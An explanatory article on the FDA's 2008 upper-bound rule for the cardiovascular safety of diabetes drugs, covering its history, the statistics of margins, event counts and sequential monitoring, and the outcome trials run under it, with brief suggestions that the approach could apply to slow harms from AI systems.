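# Upper-bound safety rules for slow harms: from FDA heart-safety trials to deployed AI systems

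## What is the FDA's upper-bound rule, and why was it written?

An upper-bound rule is a safety standard that a product meets only if the evidence rules out harm above a limit set in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, adopted one in December 2008. The agency asked makers of new type 2 diabetes drugs to show that their products did not raise the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by more than a stated amount. It withdrew the rule in 2020.

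The FDA's rule targets a slow harm, one that appears only after long exposure and takes years to measure directly. A diabetes drug lowers blood sugar fairly quickly, but if it also damages the heart, the extra heart attacks may come much later. Diabetes patients already have more heart attacks than other people, so a doctor looking at a single case usually cannot tell whether the drug caused it. The rule is relevant to AI systems because some of the harms people fear from them are also slow, such as dependence, loss of skill or worsening mental health after months or years of use.

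### The arithmetic, with an invented trial

Suppose researchers assign 10,000 people with diabetes at random, half to a new drug and half to a comparison group that gets the usual treatment without it, and follow everyone for two years. They count events, an event being one confirmed occurrence of the harm in question. Here the harm is a major cardiovascular event: a cardiovascular death, a non-fatal heart attack or a non-fatal stroke, counted together. In the drug group 110 people have one, in the comparison group 100. The risk ratio is the rate in the first group divided by the rate in the second, so 2.2 percent over 2.0 percent, or 1.10. (Researchers who know when each event happened usually report a close relative, the hazard ratio, which reads much the same way.)

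Ten extra events among 10,000 people could easily be luck. Statisticians express that doubt with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range that comes from a method which would capture the true ratio in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the trial. For counts like these, a standard approximation works on the logarithm of the ratio:

ln(risk ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

Here a and b are the numbers of people with an event in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The square root is about 0.137, and converting back from logarithms gives an interval from 0.84 to 1.44. The data are compatible with anything from a 16 percent decrease in the event rate on the drug to a 44 percent increase.

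The top of that interval, 1.44, is the upper bound. The margin is the size of harm, fixed before anyone sees the data, that the upper bound must stay below. With a margin of 1.8 this drug passes. With a margin of 1.3 it fails, although the best estimate of its risk is only 1.10. What decides the matter is largely the number of events, as appears when the same invented trial shrinks or grows while the ratio stays put:

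| People per group | Events, drug | Events, comparison | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Below 1.8? | Below 1.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 | 20 | 1.10 | 0.60 to 2.00 | No | No |
| 5,000 | 110 | 100 | 1.10 | 0.84 to 1.44 | Yes | No |
| 20,000 | 440 | 400 | 1.10 | 0.96 to 1.26 | Yes | Yes |

Researchers looking for side effects usually test whether the data show a harm. By that test, they would report no significant increase in risk in the smallest trial, because its interval of 0.60 to 2.00 includes 1. A company could get the same result simply by running a small trial. Under an upper-bound rule, these data fail because they are too uncertain to rule out a near-doubling of the risk. The rule also limits the chance of wrongly passing a drug. If a drug's true risk ratio were exactly at the margin, only about one trial in forty would clear it by luck.

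### Why blood sugar was not enough

The FDA approves diabetes drugs mainly on their effect on glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c), a blood test that tracks average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Doctors use HbA1c as an early indicator, or surrogate endpoint, to predict harms that appear later. It is a good indicator for some harms, because large trials have established that lowering blood sugar slows damage to the nerves and to the small vessels of the eyes and kidneys.

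Blood sugar is less clearly linked to disease of the heart and large arteries, as Lisa Yanoff of the FDA explained in slides published with Chong (2018), *Introductory Remarks*. Cardiovascular risk seems to begin at blood sugar levels below the threshold for diabetes, climbs more gradually from there, and is hard to separate from the effects of age, weight, kidney function and blood fats. Cardiovascular disease and stroke cause most deaths among people with diabetes, yet the FDA was approving diabetes drugs based on a test that could not predict these diseases.

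Trials had raised safety concerns about diabetes drugs for decades. In 1970 the University Group Diabetes Program, a long-running trial, reported on tolbutamide, an early diabetes pill. Patients who had taken a fixed dose for five to eight years died of cardiovascular causes at about two and a half times the rate of patients on diet alone, according to a background document the FDA (2018) prepared for its advisers. Deaths from all causes did not rise significantly, but the investigators stopped the drug. A British sub-study reported in 1998 compared 537 patients who either stayed on a drug of tolbutamide's class or added metformin, another common diabetes drug. Those who added metformin had lower blood sugar (a median HbA1c of 7.7 percent against 8.2) but more diabetes-related deaths.

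In September 2005 an FDA advisory committee voted 8 to 1 to recommend muraglitazar for controlling blood sugar. Steven Nissen of the Cleveland Clinic and colleagues used the trial documents the agency had released for the meeting to count deaths, heart attacks and strokes across five trials. These occurred in 35 of 2,374 patients on muraglitazar and 9 of 1,351 on placebo or a related drug, a risk ratio of 2.23 with a confidence interval of 1.07 to 4.66. The interval is very wide, from a 7 percent increase in risk to more than a fourfold one, because only 44 patients had any of these events. This evidence was still enough to keep the FDA from approving muraglitazar, and the manufacturer stopped developing it.

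### Rosiglitazone

Muraglitazar never reached the market, but rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, had been on sale since 1999. The FDA had approved it because it lowered blood sugar, based on trials too small to reveal an effect on the heart. *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) pooled 42 randomised trials, many of them unpublished, using summaries from the company's trial registry, FDA documents and journals. Heart attacks were 43 percent more frequent on rosiglitazone (an odds ratio of 1.43, which is almost the same as a risk ratio for rare events), with a confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.98. The odds ratio for cardiovascular deaths was 1.64, with an interval of 0.98 to 2.74.

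This evidence was weak, as Nissen and Wolski largely acknowledged. None of the trials had set out to study heart disease, most had no central committee checking the diagnoses, and the two researchers had no access to patient records. There were 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among 12,283 in the comparison groups. Dividing those totals gives rates of 0.55 and 0.59 percent, which makes the drug look slightly protective. The increase appears only when comparing patients with others in the same trial. That is the right method, since some trials had put far more people into one group than the other, but the result depended heavily on it. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, cautioned that pooled results with so few events can vary substantially with the choice of method.

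The FDA still reacted quickly. In July 2007 an FDA panel voted 20 to 3 that the evidence pointed to increased risk, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of rosiglitazone's drug class, and the label gained a boxed warning that year. An outcome trial called RECORD, meaning a randomised trial large and long enough to count the harm itself, was already under way. It compared rosiglitazone with older drugs in 4,447 patients over five and a half years. According to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*, its final results were reassuring on the main measure, cardiovascular death or hospital admission, with a hazard ratio of 0.99 and an upper bound of 1.16. The results for heart attacks alone were inconclusive, with a hazard ratio of 1.14 and an interval of 0.80 to 1.63.

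In September 2010 the FDA decided to restrict rosiglitazone to patients who were already doing well on it or had run out of alternatives, and from November 2011 patients could get it only by mail order from certified pharmacies (FDA, 2011). European regulators took it off the market. After a new review of RECORD's events produced much the same result as the first, the FDA concluded in 2013 that the data did not show more heart attacks with rosiglitazone than with the standard older drugs. It lifted the prescribing limits, and in 2015 it ended the last special requirements (FDA, 2015).

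That did not fully clear the drug. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020) analyzed patient-level records from 33 trials and found a 33 percent increase in a combined measure of heart attack, heart failure and death, with an interval of 9 to 61 percent. Heart failure accounted for much of this, with an estimated increase of 54 percent (14 to 109 percent). The estimated increase in heart attacks was 17 percent, with an interval from an 8 percent decrease to a 51 percent increase, and it fell to 9 percent when trials with only summary data were added. So the 43 percent figure was probably too high, the heart failure risk looks real, and a modest rise in heart attacks remains possible.

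Later evidence only partly supported the alarm that led to the rule, but this hardly weakens the case for it. Rosiglitazone had been on sale for eight years before anyone outside the company and the FDA pooled its heart-attack data, and the FDA then spent six more years tightening and loosening restrictions on the drug. A large enough trial, begun around the time of approval, could have established an upper bound on the risk much sooner.

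### The panel of July 2008

By the summer of 2008, the doubts extended beyond particular drugs to the goal of lowering blood sugar aggressively. In ACCORD, a large trial of that approach, 257 patients died in the intensive group and 203 died under standard treatment, a hazard ratio of 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). The intensive group had slightly fewer major cardiovascular events. Another large trial, ADVANCE, found no change in deaths or cardiovascular events.

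The FDA convened its diabetes advisers on July 1 and 2. Everyone assumed that a drug with a worrying heart signal would need a long-term trial, so the agency asked about drugs without such a signal. The panel voted 14 to 2 that those drugs should also need a long-term trial or equivalent evidence, according to FDAnews' report at the time, *Diabetes Drugs Must Undergo Cardiac Safety Studies, Advisory Committee Says*. Members discussed a five-year study, which could still be running when the drug was approved.

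One of them, Allison Goldfine of the Joslin Diabetes Center, later explained the reasoning in *Assessing the Cardiovascular Safety of Diabetes Therapies* (Goldfine, 2008). Because lowering blood sugar is valuable in itself, a company only has to rule out an unacceptable increase in risk, without proving that its drug helps the heart. Goldfine described a first trial before approval to rule out a large harm, and a longer, larger trial afterwards to narrow the range of possible risk. She also warned that companies lose their urgency about safety trials once they have a product to sell, and that a quick first trial needs patients who have many heart attacks, who are also the least able to survive if the drug is harmful.

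How large a harm should companies have to exclude? Most of the panel thought an upper bound somewhere between 1.2 and 1.4 reasonable.

### The December 2008 guidance

The rule, in FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), takes up only a few pages, and much of it concerns how to count cardiovascular events. Each company should appoint an independent committee to review these events in its mid-stage and late-stage trials, and the committee must be blinded to which treatment each patient received. Older trials had recorded the events inconsistently. Trial doctors had reported heart problems in their own words, and depending on the wording, a heart attack could end up in the database as a cardiac disorder, a test result or a complication of a procedure. When FDA reviewers searched the short-term trials of saxagliptin, a drug then awaiting approval, using a broad set of terms, they found 58 events on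 the drug and 25 in a much smaller comparison group, an odds ratio of 0.90. With a narrower set, they found 4 and 7, a ratio of 0.21.

The FDA's second demand was that companies include older patients, patients with advanced disease and patients with some kidney impairment, both to collect enough events and because these were the people who would take the drug. Trials before 2008 had mostly enrolled people in their mid-fifties with fairly recent diabetes, and had often excluded anyone with recent heart trouble. Such people have few heart attacks on any treatment. By the narrower count, the full trial programmes of saxagliptin and two other drugs under review that year had yielded 40, 38 and 18 events. The FDA also expected trials to last longer than the usual three to six months, and gave two years as an example of a minimum. It asked companies to write down in advance how they would pool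 their trials.

Then came the limits. They apply to the upper bound of the two-sided 95 percent interval around the risk ratio at the time a company seeks approval:

- At 1.8 or above, the company has not shown enough. It should run an additional large safety trial before it applies.
- Between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA may approve the drug if the overall balance of benefit and risk supports it, but the company will generally have to run a trial after approval that brings the bound below 1.3.
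- Below 1.3, and again with a favourable overall balance, the company generally needs no further cardiovascular trial.

The FDA also warned against applying the first limit mechanically. It wrote that a point estimate of 1.5 (the single best guess at the risk ratio) would not be reassuring, even with an upper bound under 1.8. The interval is symmetrical on the logarithmic scale, so an estimate of 1.5 with an upper bound just under 1.8 implies a lower bound of about 1.25. A drug with that result would have passed the test even though the data showed, with the usual degree of confidence, that it raised cardiovascular risk by at least a quarter.

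The final limit of 1.3 is in the middle of the range that most of the panel favoured. The entry limit of 1.8 is far looser than anything in that range, and the guidance doesn't explain how either number was derived. Under these limits, a company could bring a drug to market while its data were still consistent with an increase in risk of up to 80 percent, as long as it kept collecting data.

A 2007 law let the FDA require the post-approval trial, but the rest of the guidance was advice. The FDA states in it that "should" means recommended but not required, and that companies may propose another approach. In practice, the agency applied the recommendations to every new drug for type 2 diabetes, whether or not its early trials had raised concern. European regulators published similar expectations in 2012 but set no margins, according to *Clinical Development Approaches and Statistical Methodologies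 to Prospectively Assess the Cardiovascular Risk* (2015), by members of the Cardiac Safety Research Consortium.

### An early count is not an early indicator

Both before and after approval, the committee counted actual heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, sometimes along with closely related events such as hospital admission for unstable heart disease. The 1.8 limit, which applied before approval, was therefore a check on the real outcome rather than on an early indicator. The two stages differed in how many events the company had and how large a harm it had to exclude.

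For the early check on dapagliflozin, a later drug, the company pooled its pre-approval trials, which had 9,339 patients and 178 events, and found a hazard ratio of 0.81 with an upper bound of 1.09. Canagliflozin, another later drug, had only 40 events in its pre-approval trials. Another 161 came from an interim look (a planned analysis before a study ends) at an outcome trial that was still running. The combined hazard ratio was 0.91 with an upper bound of 1.22.

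The FDA continued to use HbA1c to judge whether a drug worked, and used the count of events to help judge whether it was safe for the heart. An early count is small, and the width of its confidence interval reflects the resulting uncertainty. Early indicators have a further problem that a confidence interval doesn't reflect, which is that a change in the indicator may not mean a change in the harm. Suppose an AI firm wanted to apply the FDA's first step to dependence on a chatbot. It would need confirmed cases of dependence among its early users. Minutes of use per day would be an indicator, and someone would first have to show that they predict dependence. Goldfine had the same worry about the quick measures available for the heart, including weight, blood pressure and the thickness of the artery wall in the neck. She wrote that studies of these "cannot replace outcome-based trials".

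## How much data does the rule need, and what can slip through it?

An upper bound falls slowly as events accumulate. Halving the gap between the estimate and the bound, on a logarithmic scale, takes four times as many events. A short formula gives the number of events a company has to collect for any margin, and rearranging it gives the chance that a harmful product passes.

### The event formula

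The calculation for the invented diabetes trial relied on a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the logarithm of the risk ratio. It was √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂). When the harm is fairly rare, 1/n₁ and 1/n₂ are tiny next to 1/a and 1/b and hardly matter. If the groups are also equal in size and the true ratio is not far from 1, each group has about half the events. Write d for the total number of events, so that a and b are both about d/2, and the standard error becomes

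√(2/d + 2/d) = 2/√d

The upper bound is then

upper bound = estimated ratio × exp(1.96 × 2/√d)

where exp converts back from logarithms. The group sizes have dropped out. The invented trial with 5,000 people per group had 210 events, and the shortcut gives 1.10 × exp(0.27), or 1.44, the same bound as the full formula.

How many events should a company plan for? If its drug has no effect on the heart, it will want a good chance of passing, and planners often choose 90 percent (statisticians call this chance the power of the trial). Over many repetitions of the trial, the logarithm of the estimate would scatter around zero, and nine times out of ten it would land below 1.28 × 2/√d. The trial passes when that logarithm plus 1.96 × 2/√d is less than the logarithm of the margin. So the company needs

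1.28 × 2/√d + 1.96 × 2/√d = ln(margin)

which rearranges to

d = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln margin)²

For a margin of 1.8, the logarithm is 0.588 and d is about 122 events. For a margin of 1.3, the logarithm is 0.262 and d is about 611. Tightening the margin from 1.8 to 1.3 therefore requires about five times as many events, and a margin of 1.1 would require about 4,600.

Real trial plans agree closely with these figures. Rosenstock, Perkovic and colleagues (2018), in *Rationale, design, and baseline characteristics*, describe an outcome trial of the diabetes drug linagliptin that targeted 611 events, with a margin of 1.3 and 90 percent power. SUSTAIN-6, a trial of semaglutide designed to exclude 1.8 before approval, targeted at least 122 events, according to the FDA's 2018 background document. Nissen, Wolski and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular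 Events*, report that their trial of the weight-loss drug targeted 87 events for a margin of 2.0 and 378 for 1.4, compared with 87 and 371 from the formula.

The shortcut depends on equal groups. David Schoenfeld published a more general version in 1981, and *The Safe Logrank Test* (ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) also sets it out. It replaces the 4 with 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people in one of the groups. With an even split, that is 4. If only one person in ten is in the comparison group, it is about 11, and the 1.3 margin then takes roughly 1,700 events. In the muraglitazar data, the 44 events split 35 to 9, partly because the groups were unequal and partly because the drug's apparent risk was so high. They produced an interval about as wide as 29 evenly split events would have.

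The person-years a trial needs are the required number of events divided by the yearly rate of the harm. The planners of Nissen and colleagues' trial assumed that 1.5 percent of untreated patients would have a major cardiovascular event each year. At that rate, 611 events take about 41,000 person-years, for instance 20,000 people followed for two years. Companies can reduce this by recruiting patients at higher risk. *Alogliptin after Acute Coronary Syndrome in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (White, Cannon and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of 5,380 patients who had suffered a heart attack or unstable angina 15 to 90 days before enrolling. They had 621 events over a median of 18 months, or only about 8,000 person-years. If a harm affects one person in a thousand each year and there is no high-risk group to recruit from, 611 events would take about 600,000 person-years.

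### The odds of passing

The formula for the upper bound also gives the largest estimate that can pass. With 122 events and a margin of 1.8, it is 1.8 divided by exp(0.355), or about 1.26. With 611 events and a margin of 1.3, it is about 1.11. So a company that collects only the planned number of events needs an estimate well below the margin. The formula also reproduces the values of 1.31 and 1.14 that Nissen and colleagues' plan lists for its two tests.

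Estimates vary by luck, however, and a harmful drug can draw a low one. The chance that a product passes is

Φ( (ln margin − ln true ratio) × √d/2 − 1.96 )

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the value in brackets. For the two FDA limits this gives:

| True risk ratio | Chance of passing 1.8 with 122 events | Chance of passing 1.3 with 611 events |
|---|---|---|
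| 0.9 | 97% | 99% or more |
| 1.0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 78% | 54% |
| 1.2 | 61% | 17% |
| 1.3 | 44% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 17% | about 0.01% |
| 1.8 | 2.5% | practically zero |

A drug that raises cardiovascular risk by 30 percent, the amount the final limit is meant to exclude, has a 44 percent chance of passing the entry limit. A drug that raises risk by 50 percent has about a one in six chance. The final test would almost certainly reject the second drug, but by then patients may have been taking it for several years. The amount of harm the entry limit lets through therefore depends on how quickly the second trial follows.

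Each test also wrongly fails one harmless drug in ten. The company can collect more events and repeat the analysis, correcting for the earlier look, but this takes time and money and delays patients' access to the drug.

The FDA's warning about a drug with an estimate of 1.5 applies mainly to companies that submit an unusually large amount of data. With 122 events, such a drug fails anyway, because its upper bound can drop below 1.8 only once the trial has more than about 460 events.

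A larger trial makes a slightly harmful drug more likely to pass. A drug with a true ratio of 1.1 has a 54 percent chance of passing the 1.3 limit with 611 events and a 90 percent chance with about 1,500 events. The rule is meant to allow harm below the margin, but that harm can still be large in absolute terms. At a background rate of 1.5 percent a year, a ratio of 1.1 means 1,500 extra events a year for every million users.

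These odds hold only if the trial measures the right ratio. Several common problems push the measured ratio towards 1, which helps the company in this kind of trial.

One reason a harmful drug can pass is that patients stop taking it. About a fifth of the patients on alogliptin stopped early in White and colleagues' trial, and only 27 percent of those assigned naltrexone-bupropion were still taking it after two years. The main analysis usually still counts these patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, because dropping them could make the groups less comparable. Suppose a drug raises risk by 50 percent while people take it, the extra risk vanishes when they stop, and the average patient takes it for half of the trial. The trial will then measure a risk ratio of about 1.25 instead of 1.5. The drug's chance of passing the 1.8 limit rises from 17 to 52 percent, and its chance of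 passing the 1.3 limit rises from 0.01 to 7 percent.

Misdiagnosed events have a similar effect. If the drug group has 150 heart attacks and the control group has 100, and each group also has 50 cases of chest pain wrongly recorded as heart attacks, the ratio drops from 1.5 to 1.33. Careless follow-up hurts the company in a trial meant to prove that a drug works, because it hides the benefit, but in a safety trial it hides the harm. The FDA therefore has good reason to insist that an independent committee check each event.

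The timing of events matters even more for slow harms. The formula counts events but ignores when they happen, which is reasonable only if the risk ratio stays roughly constant. If a drug has no effect on risk for two years and then raises it by 50%, and only a quarter of a trial's 611 events fall in the later period, the average ratio is about 1.11 and the drug meets the 1.3 limit about half the time. Recruiting very sick patients makes this worse because the trial reaches its target number of events sooner. A rule for slow harms therefore needs a minimum length of exposure as well as a minimum number of events.

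### A burden of proof and an alarm

A product that fails an upper-bound test may still be safe. Even if the estimate is exactly 1.00, it takes 45 events to bring the bound below 1.8 and 224 to bring it below 1.3. With 20 events, a harmless product fails the 1.8 test about three times in four, because the rule puts the burden of proof on the maker, who has too little data to meet it.

An alarm, by contrast, goes off when the data show that a harm is probably real, which means that the lower bound of the same interval is above 1. With little data, an alarm almost never goes off, whether or not the product is dangerous. If a drug raises risk by half, the chance of an alarm is about 25 percent with 40 events, 61 percent with 122 events, and nearly 100 percent with 611.

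Some invented results, with intervals from the shortcut formula, show how the two can combine:

| Events | Estimate | 95% interval | Alarm? | Below 1.8? | Below 1.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.50 | 0.81 to 2.79 | No | No | No |
| 122 | 1.00 | 0.70 to 1.43 | No | Yes | No |
| 122 | 1.50 | 1.05 to 2.14 | Yes | No | No |
| 611 | 1.05 | 0.90 to 1.23 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2,500 | 1.12 | 1.04 to 1.21 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

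A regulator who relied only on alarms would treat the product with 40 events like the one with 611, since neither triggers an alarm, even though the first could be nearly tripling the risk. A regulator who relied only on the burden of proof would not distinguish the product with 40 events from the one with 122 events and an estimate of 1.50. Both fail, but they call for different responses. The first needs more data, perhaps with sales restricted in the meantime. The second probably causes harm, and it would be hard to defend continuing to expose people to it in order to narrow the interval.

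The results in the last row are consistent, because a harm can be both real and smaller than the margin. Very large studies will often produce such results. Neither test can determine whether the benefits are worth a 12 percent increase in risk, so someone has to decide.

So a sound scheme needs both a burden of proof and an alarm, with a different consequence attached to each. The naltrexone-bupropion trial, for example, allowed its monitoring committee to stop early for established harm, but not for an early pass of the 1.4 margin. The FDA's rule put the burden of proof on every new diabetes drug. In October 2018 the agency asked its advisers whether that was still necessary or whether to require proof only after a warning sign, which would in effect have replaced the burden of proof with an alarm.

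Testing for many harms at once makes both kinds of error more common. Suppose a regulator tracks 20 unrelated harms of a product that causes none of them. A single check has about a 40 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm. If the product has to pass 20 upper-bound tests, each with 90 percent power, it has only a 12 percent chance of passing them all. Choosing a few harms in advance, or planning each test with far more events, works better.

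### Why repeated checks cause errors

The 95 percent in an ordinary confidence interval applies to a single analysis at a sample size chosen in advance. Companies and safety committees usually want an answer sooner, the company about whether it has passed and the committee about whether to stop the trial. If they keep recomputing the interval and act the first time it gives the answer they are looking for, they will be wrong more often than the 95 percent implies.

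*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of finding a false difference between two identical treatments when a two-sided test at the 5 percent level is repeated at equally spaced looks at the accumulating data. The chance is 5 percent with one look, 8 percent with two, 14 with five, 19 with ten and 37 with a hundred. With unlimited looks, a false difference is certain. The error grows more slowly than in separate experiments, where ten tests would give a 40 percent chance of at least one false difference, because each look includes all the data from the one before. Online companies face the same problem in A/B tests, which randomly show users one of two versions of a product. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found false-positive rates above 8 percent with two uncorrected looks and 11 percent with four.

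The mistake to worry about with an upper-bound rule is a wrong pass. If a product's true ratio is exactly at the margin, the chance of a wrong pass rises from 2.5 percent to nearly 10 percent when the maker can check the results ten times and stop at the first pass. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm in the same way, through the interval's lower bound.

### Planned looks and alpha spending

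Medical statisticians worked out corrections for this in the 1970s. In a group-sequential design, researchers fix the number of looks in advance and replace 1.96 with larger multipliers, which keeps the overall chance of an error across all the looks at the intended level.

Stuart Pocock's version uses the same multiplier at every look. For five looks it is 2.41, equivalent to testing each time at about the 1.6 percent level instead of 5 percent. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's version starts out extremely strict and relaxes. With five equally spaced looks, its multipliers are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04, and the last of these corresponds to a test at about the 4 percent level, as *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* notes. It is strictest at the start because early results rest on few events and are the most likely to mislead, so only an overwhelming one should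 end a trial. A company that waits for the last look then faces a test only slightly stricter than if there had been no earlier looks.

Analyzing the data repeatedly only modestly increases the number of events a trial may need. ter Schure and colleagues consider a trial designed to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent reduction in risk. A single analysis needs 195 events. With ten analyses, the maximum rises to 205 for an O'Brien–Fleming design and 245 for a Pocock design, but the trial can stop well before that if the effect is clear.

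Real committees do not always meet on schedule, and events do not arrive evenly. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this by treating the total permitted error, which statisticians call alpha, as a budget. A spending function fixes how much of the budget may be gone by the time a given share of the planned events has occurred. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the function that imitates O'Brien and Fleming:

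error spent by share t = 2 × (1 − Φ(z/√t))

For a total of 2.5 percent, z is 2.24, so that the function reaches 2.5 percent at t = 1. Halfway through the trial, the function has released only 0.15 percent. The multiplier at each look is calculated from the amount newly released. Researchers can choose when to look as the trial proceeds, provided that the results do not influence the timing.

White and colleagues combined this method with the FDA's two limits. They planned looks at 80, 100, 125 and 150 events to rule out a ratio of 1.8, with a total error of 2.5 percent across the four. If none succeeded, the trial would stop as futile. If one did, the trial would continue to looks at 550 and 650 events for the 1.3 limit, with a separate error allowance of 1.0 percent for the first and 1.5 percent for the second. The first look came at 83 events, where the corrected upper bound was 1.51, so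 the drug cleared the 1.8 limit. At 550 events the estimate was 0.96 and the corrected bound was 1.17. An ordinary interval would have given about 1.13, because it uses a multiplier of 1.96 instead of the 2.33 that corresponds to a 1.0 percent error. The correction didn't change the result for this drug, which was far from the limit, but it could have turned a pass into a fail for a drug with an estimate near 1.1.

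### Intervals that stay valid at every moment

A group-sequential design still needs a planned end. Once a trial has used up its error budget, extending it to test again would exceed the permitted error. This makes the design awkward for a product that stays on the market for years while data keep arriving.

The alternative is a confidence sequence, which *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines as a series of confidence intervals that is valid as a whole, however long it runs. Each ordinary 95 percent interval has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value, but over a long series some will almost surely miss it. With a 95 percent confidence sequence, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every interval in the series contains the true value. Researchers can therefore check after each event, stop whenever they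 like, or continue past their planned stopping point.

One way to build such a guarantee is ter Schure and colleagues' test, which works like a bet. Say a company wants to rule out a ratio of 1.3. While the two groups have equal numbers of people at risk, each new event has a 56.5 percent chance (1.3/2.3) of falling in the product group if the true ratio is 1.3, and a 50 percent chance if the product is harmless. The company starts with a stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 1.15 (50/43.5) when an event falls in the comparison group and by 0.885 (50/56.5) when one falls in the product group. If the true ratio is 1.3, the stake does not grow on average, and a theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville implies that its chance of ever reaching 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, however long the bet goes on. So the company may declare a pass the first time the stake reaches 40.

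For a harmless product, the stake reaches 40 after about 440 events on average, fewer than the 611 of the fixed design, but some harmless products take much longer. By the 611th event, only about four in five will have passed, compared with nine in ten under a single planned test. It takes about 840 events for nine in ten to pass. In simulations by ter Schure and colleagues, their test likewise needed a larger maximum number of events than the standard one, but about the same number or fewer on average.

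Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, point out that most studies have a practical limit on sample size, since drug companies can enrol only so many patients and technology companies have only so many users. Such studies don't need a confidence sequence's validity at infinitely large sample sizes. Their method instead guarantees coverage at every moment between a chosen start and a chosen end, which allows narrower intervals. In one of their simulated experiments, with six treatments, a confidence sequence did not separate the two best within 1,500 observations, while their method did so after about 800.

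To compare the methods, suppose a product's estimated ratio is exactly 1.00. The upper bound of a two-sided 95 percent interval would be approximately:

| When researchers may check | Upper bound at 122 events | Upper bound at 611 events |
|---|---|---|
| Once only (ordinary interval) | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Five planned looks, O'Brien–Fleming | 2.28 | 1.18 |
| Five planned looks, Pocock | 1.55 | 1.22 |
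| Any moment from event 122 to event 611 | 1.64 | 1.25 |
| Any moment, without end | 1.83 | 1.28 |

The last row uses a standard confidence sequence tuned to be narrowest at 611 events. Its multiplier at that point is about 3.04, so bringing the bound back down to 1.17 would take roughly 2.4 times as many events. With 611 events, a product with an estimate of 1.05 would pass the 1.3 limit under either five-look design but fail it under the design with unlimited looks.

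The best method depends on the decision. Mathis and Waudby-Smith found that group-sequential designs are more likely to reach a conclusion by the end of a study, while continuous monitoring tends to reach one sooner. For the burden of proof, a few planned looks are usually enough, because the maker can wait for the next one and loses little precision. For an alarm, every week of delay exposes more people to a harm that the data may already show, so the wider interval of continuous monitoring is often worth accepting.

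## What happened when the rule was applied?

By October 2018, eight diabetes drugs had completed an outcome trial under the rule. None raised the rate of major cardiovascular events, and four lowered it. The FDA also required upper-bound trials for a weight-loss drug and an arthritis drug, but the weight-loss trial ended early without a conclusive result, and the arthritis drug failed its trial.

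### The diabetes trials

The clearest change was in the amount of data. In its background document for the October 2018 advisory meeting, the FDA compared the events in the original trial programmes of three drugs under review in 2008 with those in their later outcome trials. The upper bounds in this table are calculated with the event formula, assuming two equal groups and an estimated ratio of exactly 1.00.

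| Drug | Events before the rule | Upper bound | Outcome trial | Events in that trial | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 40 | 1.86 | SAVOR-TIMI | 1,222 | 1.12 |
| Liraglutide | 38 | 1.89 | LEADER | 1,302 | 1.11 |
| Alogliptin | 18 | 2.52 | EXAMINE | 621 | 1.17 |

So with the data that companies used to collect, even a perfectly neutral result would have left all three drugs above the 1.8 limit.

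SAVOR-TIMI accumulated its cardiovascular events by enrolling many sick people. Its researchers randomly assigned 16,492 patients, half to saxagliptin and half to placebo. On average, the patients were 65 years old and had lived with diabetes for 12 years. Nearly 80 percent already had cardiovascular disease, whereas only 3 to 13 percent of patients in saxagliptin's earlier late-stage trials had a history of coronary disease. Everyone kept their usual treatment, and doctors could adjust it or add most other diabetes drugs, so the trial compared saxagliptin plus ordinary care with ordinary care alone. After a median of 2.1 years, the hazard ratio was 1.00, with a confidence interval of 0.89 to 1.12.

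The four drugs that lowered the rate were liraglutide, semaglutide, empagliflozin and canagliflozin. In LEADER, the liraglutide trial, the hazard ratio was 0.87, with an interval of 0.78 to 0.97. SUSTAIN-6, the semaglutide trial, was designed only to test against the 1.8 limit and had just 3,297 patients, but it still showed a statistically significant reduction.

A drug can pass on a combined count of cardiovascular deaths, non-fatal heart attacks and non-fatal strokes even if one of the three becomes more common. In EMPA-REG OUTCOME, the empagliflozin trial, most of the improvement came from fewer cardiovascular deaths. Non-fatal heart attacks changed little, and there was a hint of more non-fatal strokes.

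Results also differed among drugs in the same class. Trials of lixisenatide and exenatide, which are in liraglutide's class, found no increase in events but no clear reduction either. The FDA could not tell whether the drugs really differ, the results differed by chance, or the trials were too different to compare. The lixisenatide trial enrolled people who had recently had a heart attack or unstable angina. It recorded 805 events and followed patients for about a year and a half less than LEADER did. If the benefit of these drugs builds up slowly, a short trial could miss it, just as it could miss a slow harm.

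### Harms the limits did not cover

The rule was applied only to heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The SAVOR-TIMI researchers also recorded hospital admissions for heart failure, which occurred in 3.5 percent of patients on saxagliptin and 2.8 percent on placebo. The hazard ratio was 1.27, with an interval of 1.07 to 1.51. If heart failure had been the chosen outcome, saxagliptin would have failed the 1.3 limit and also set off an alarm.

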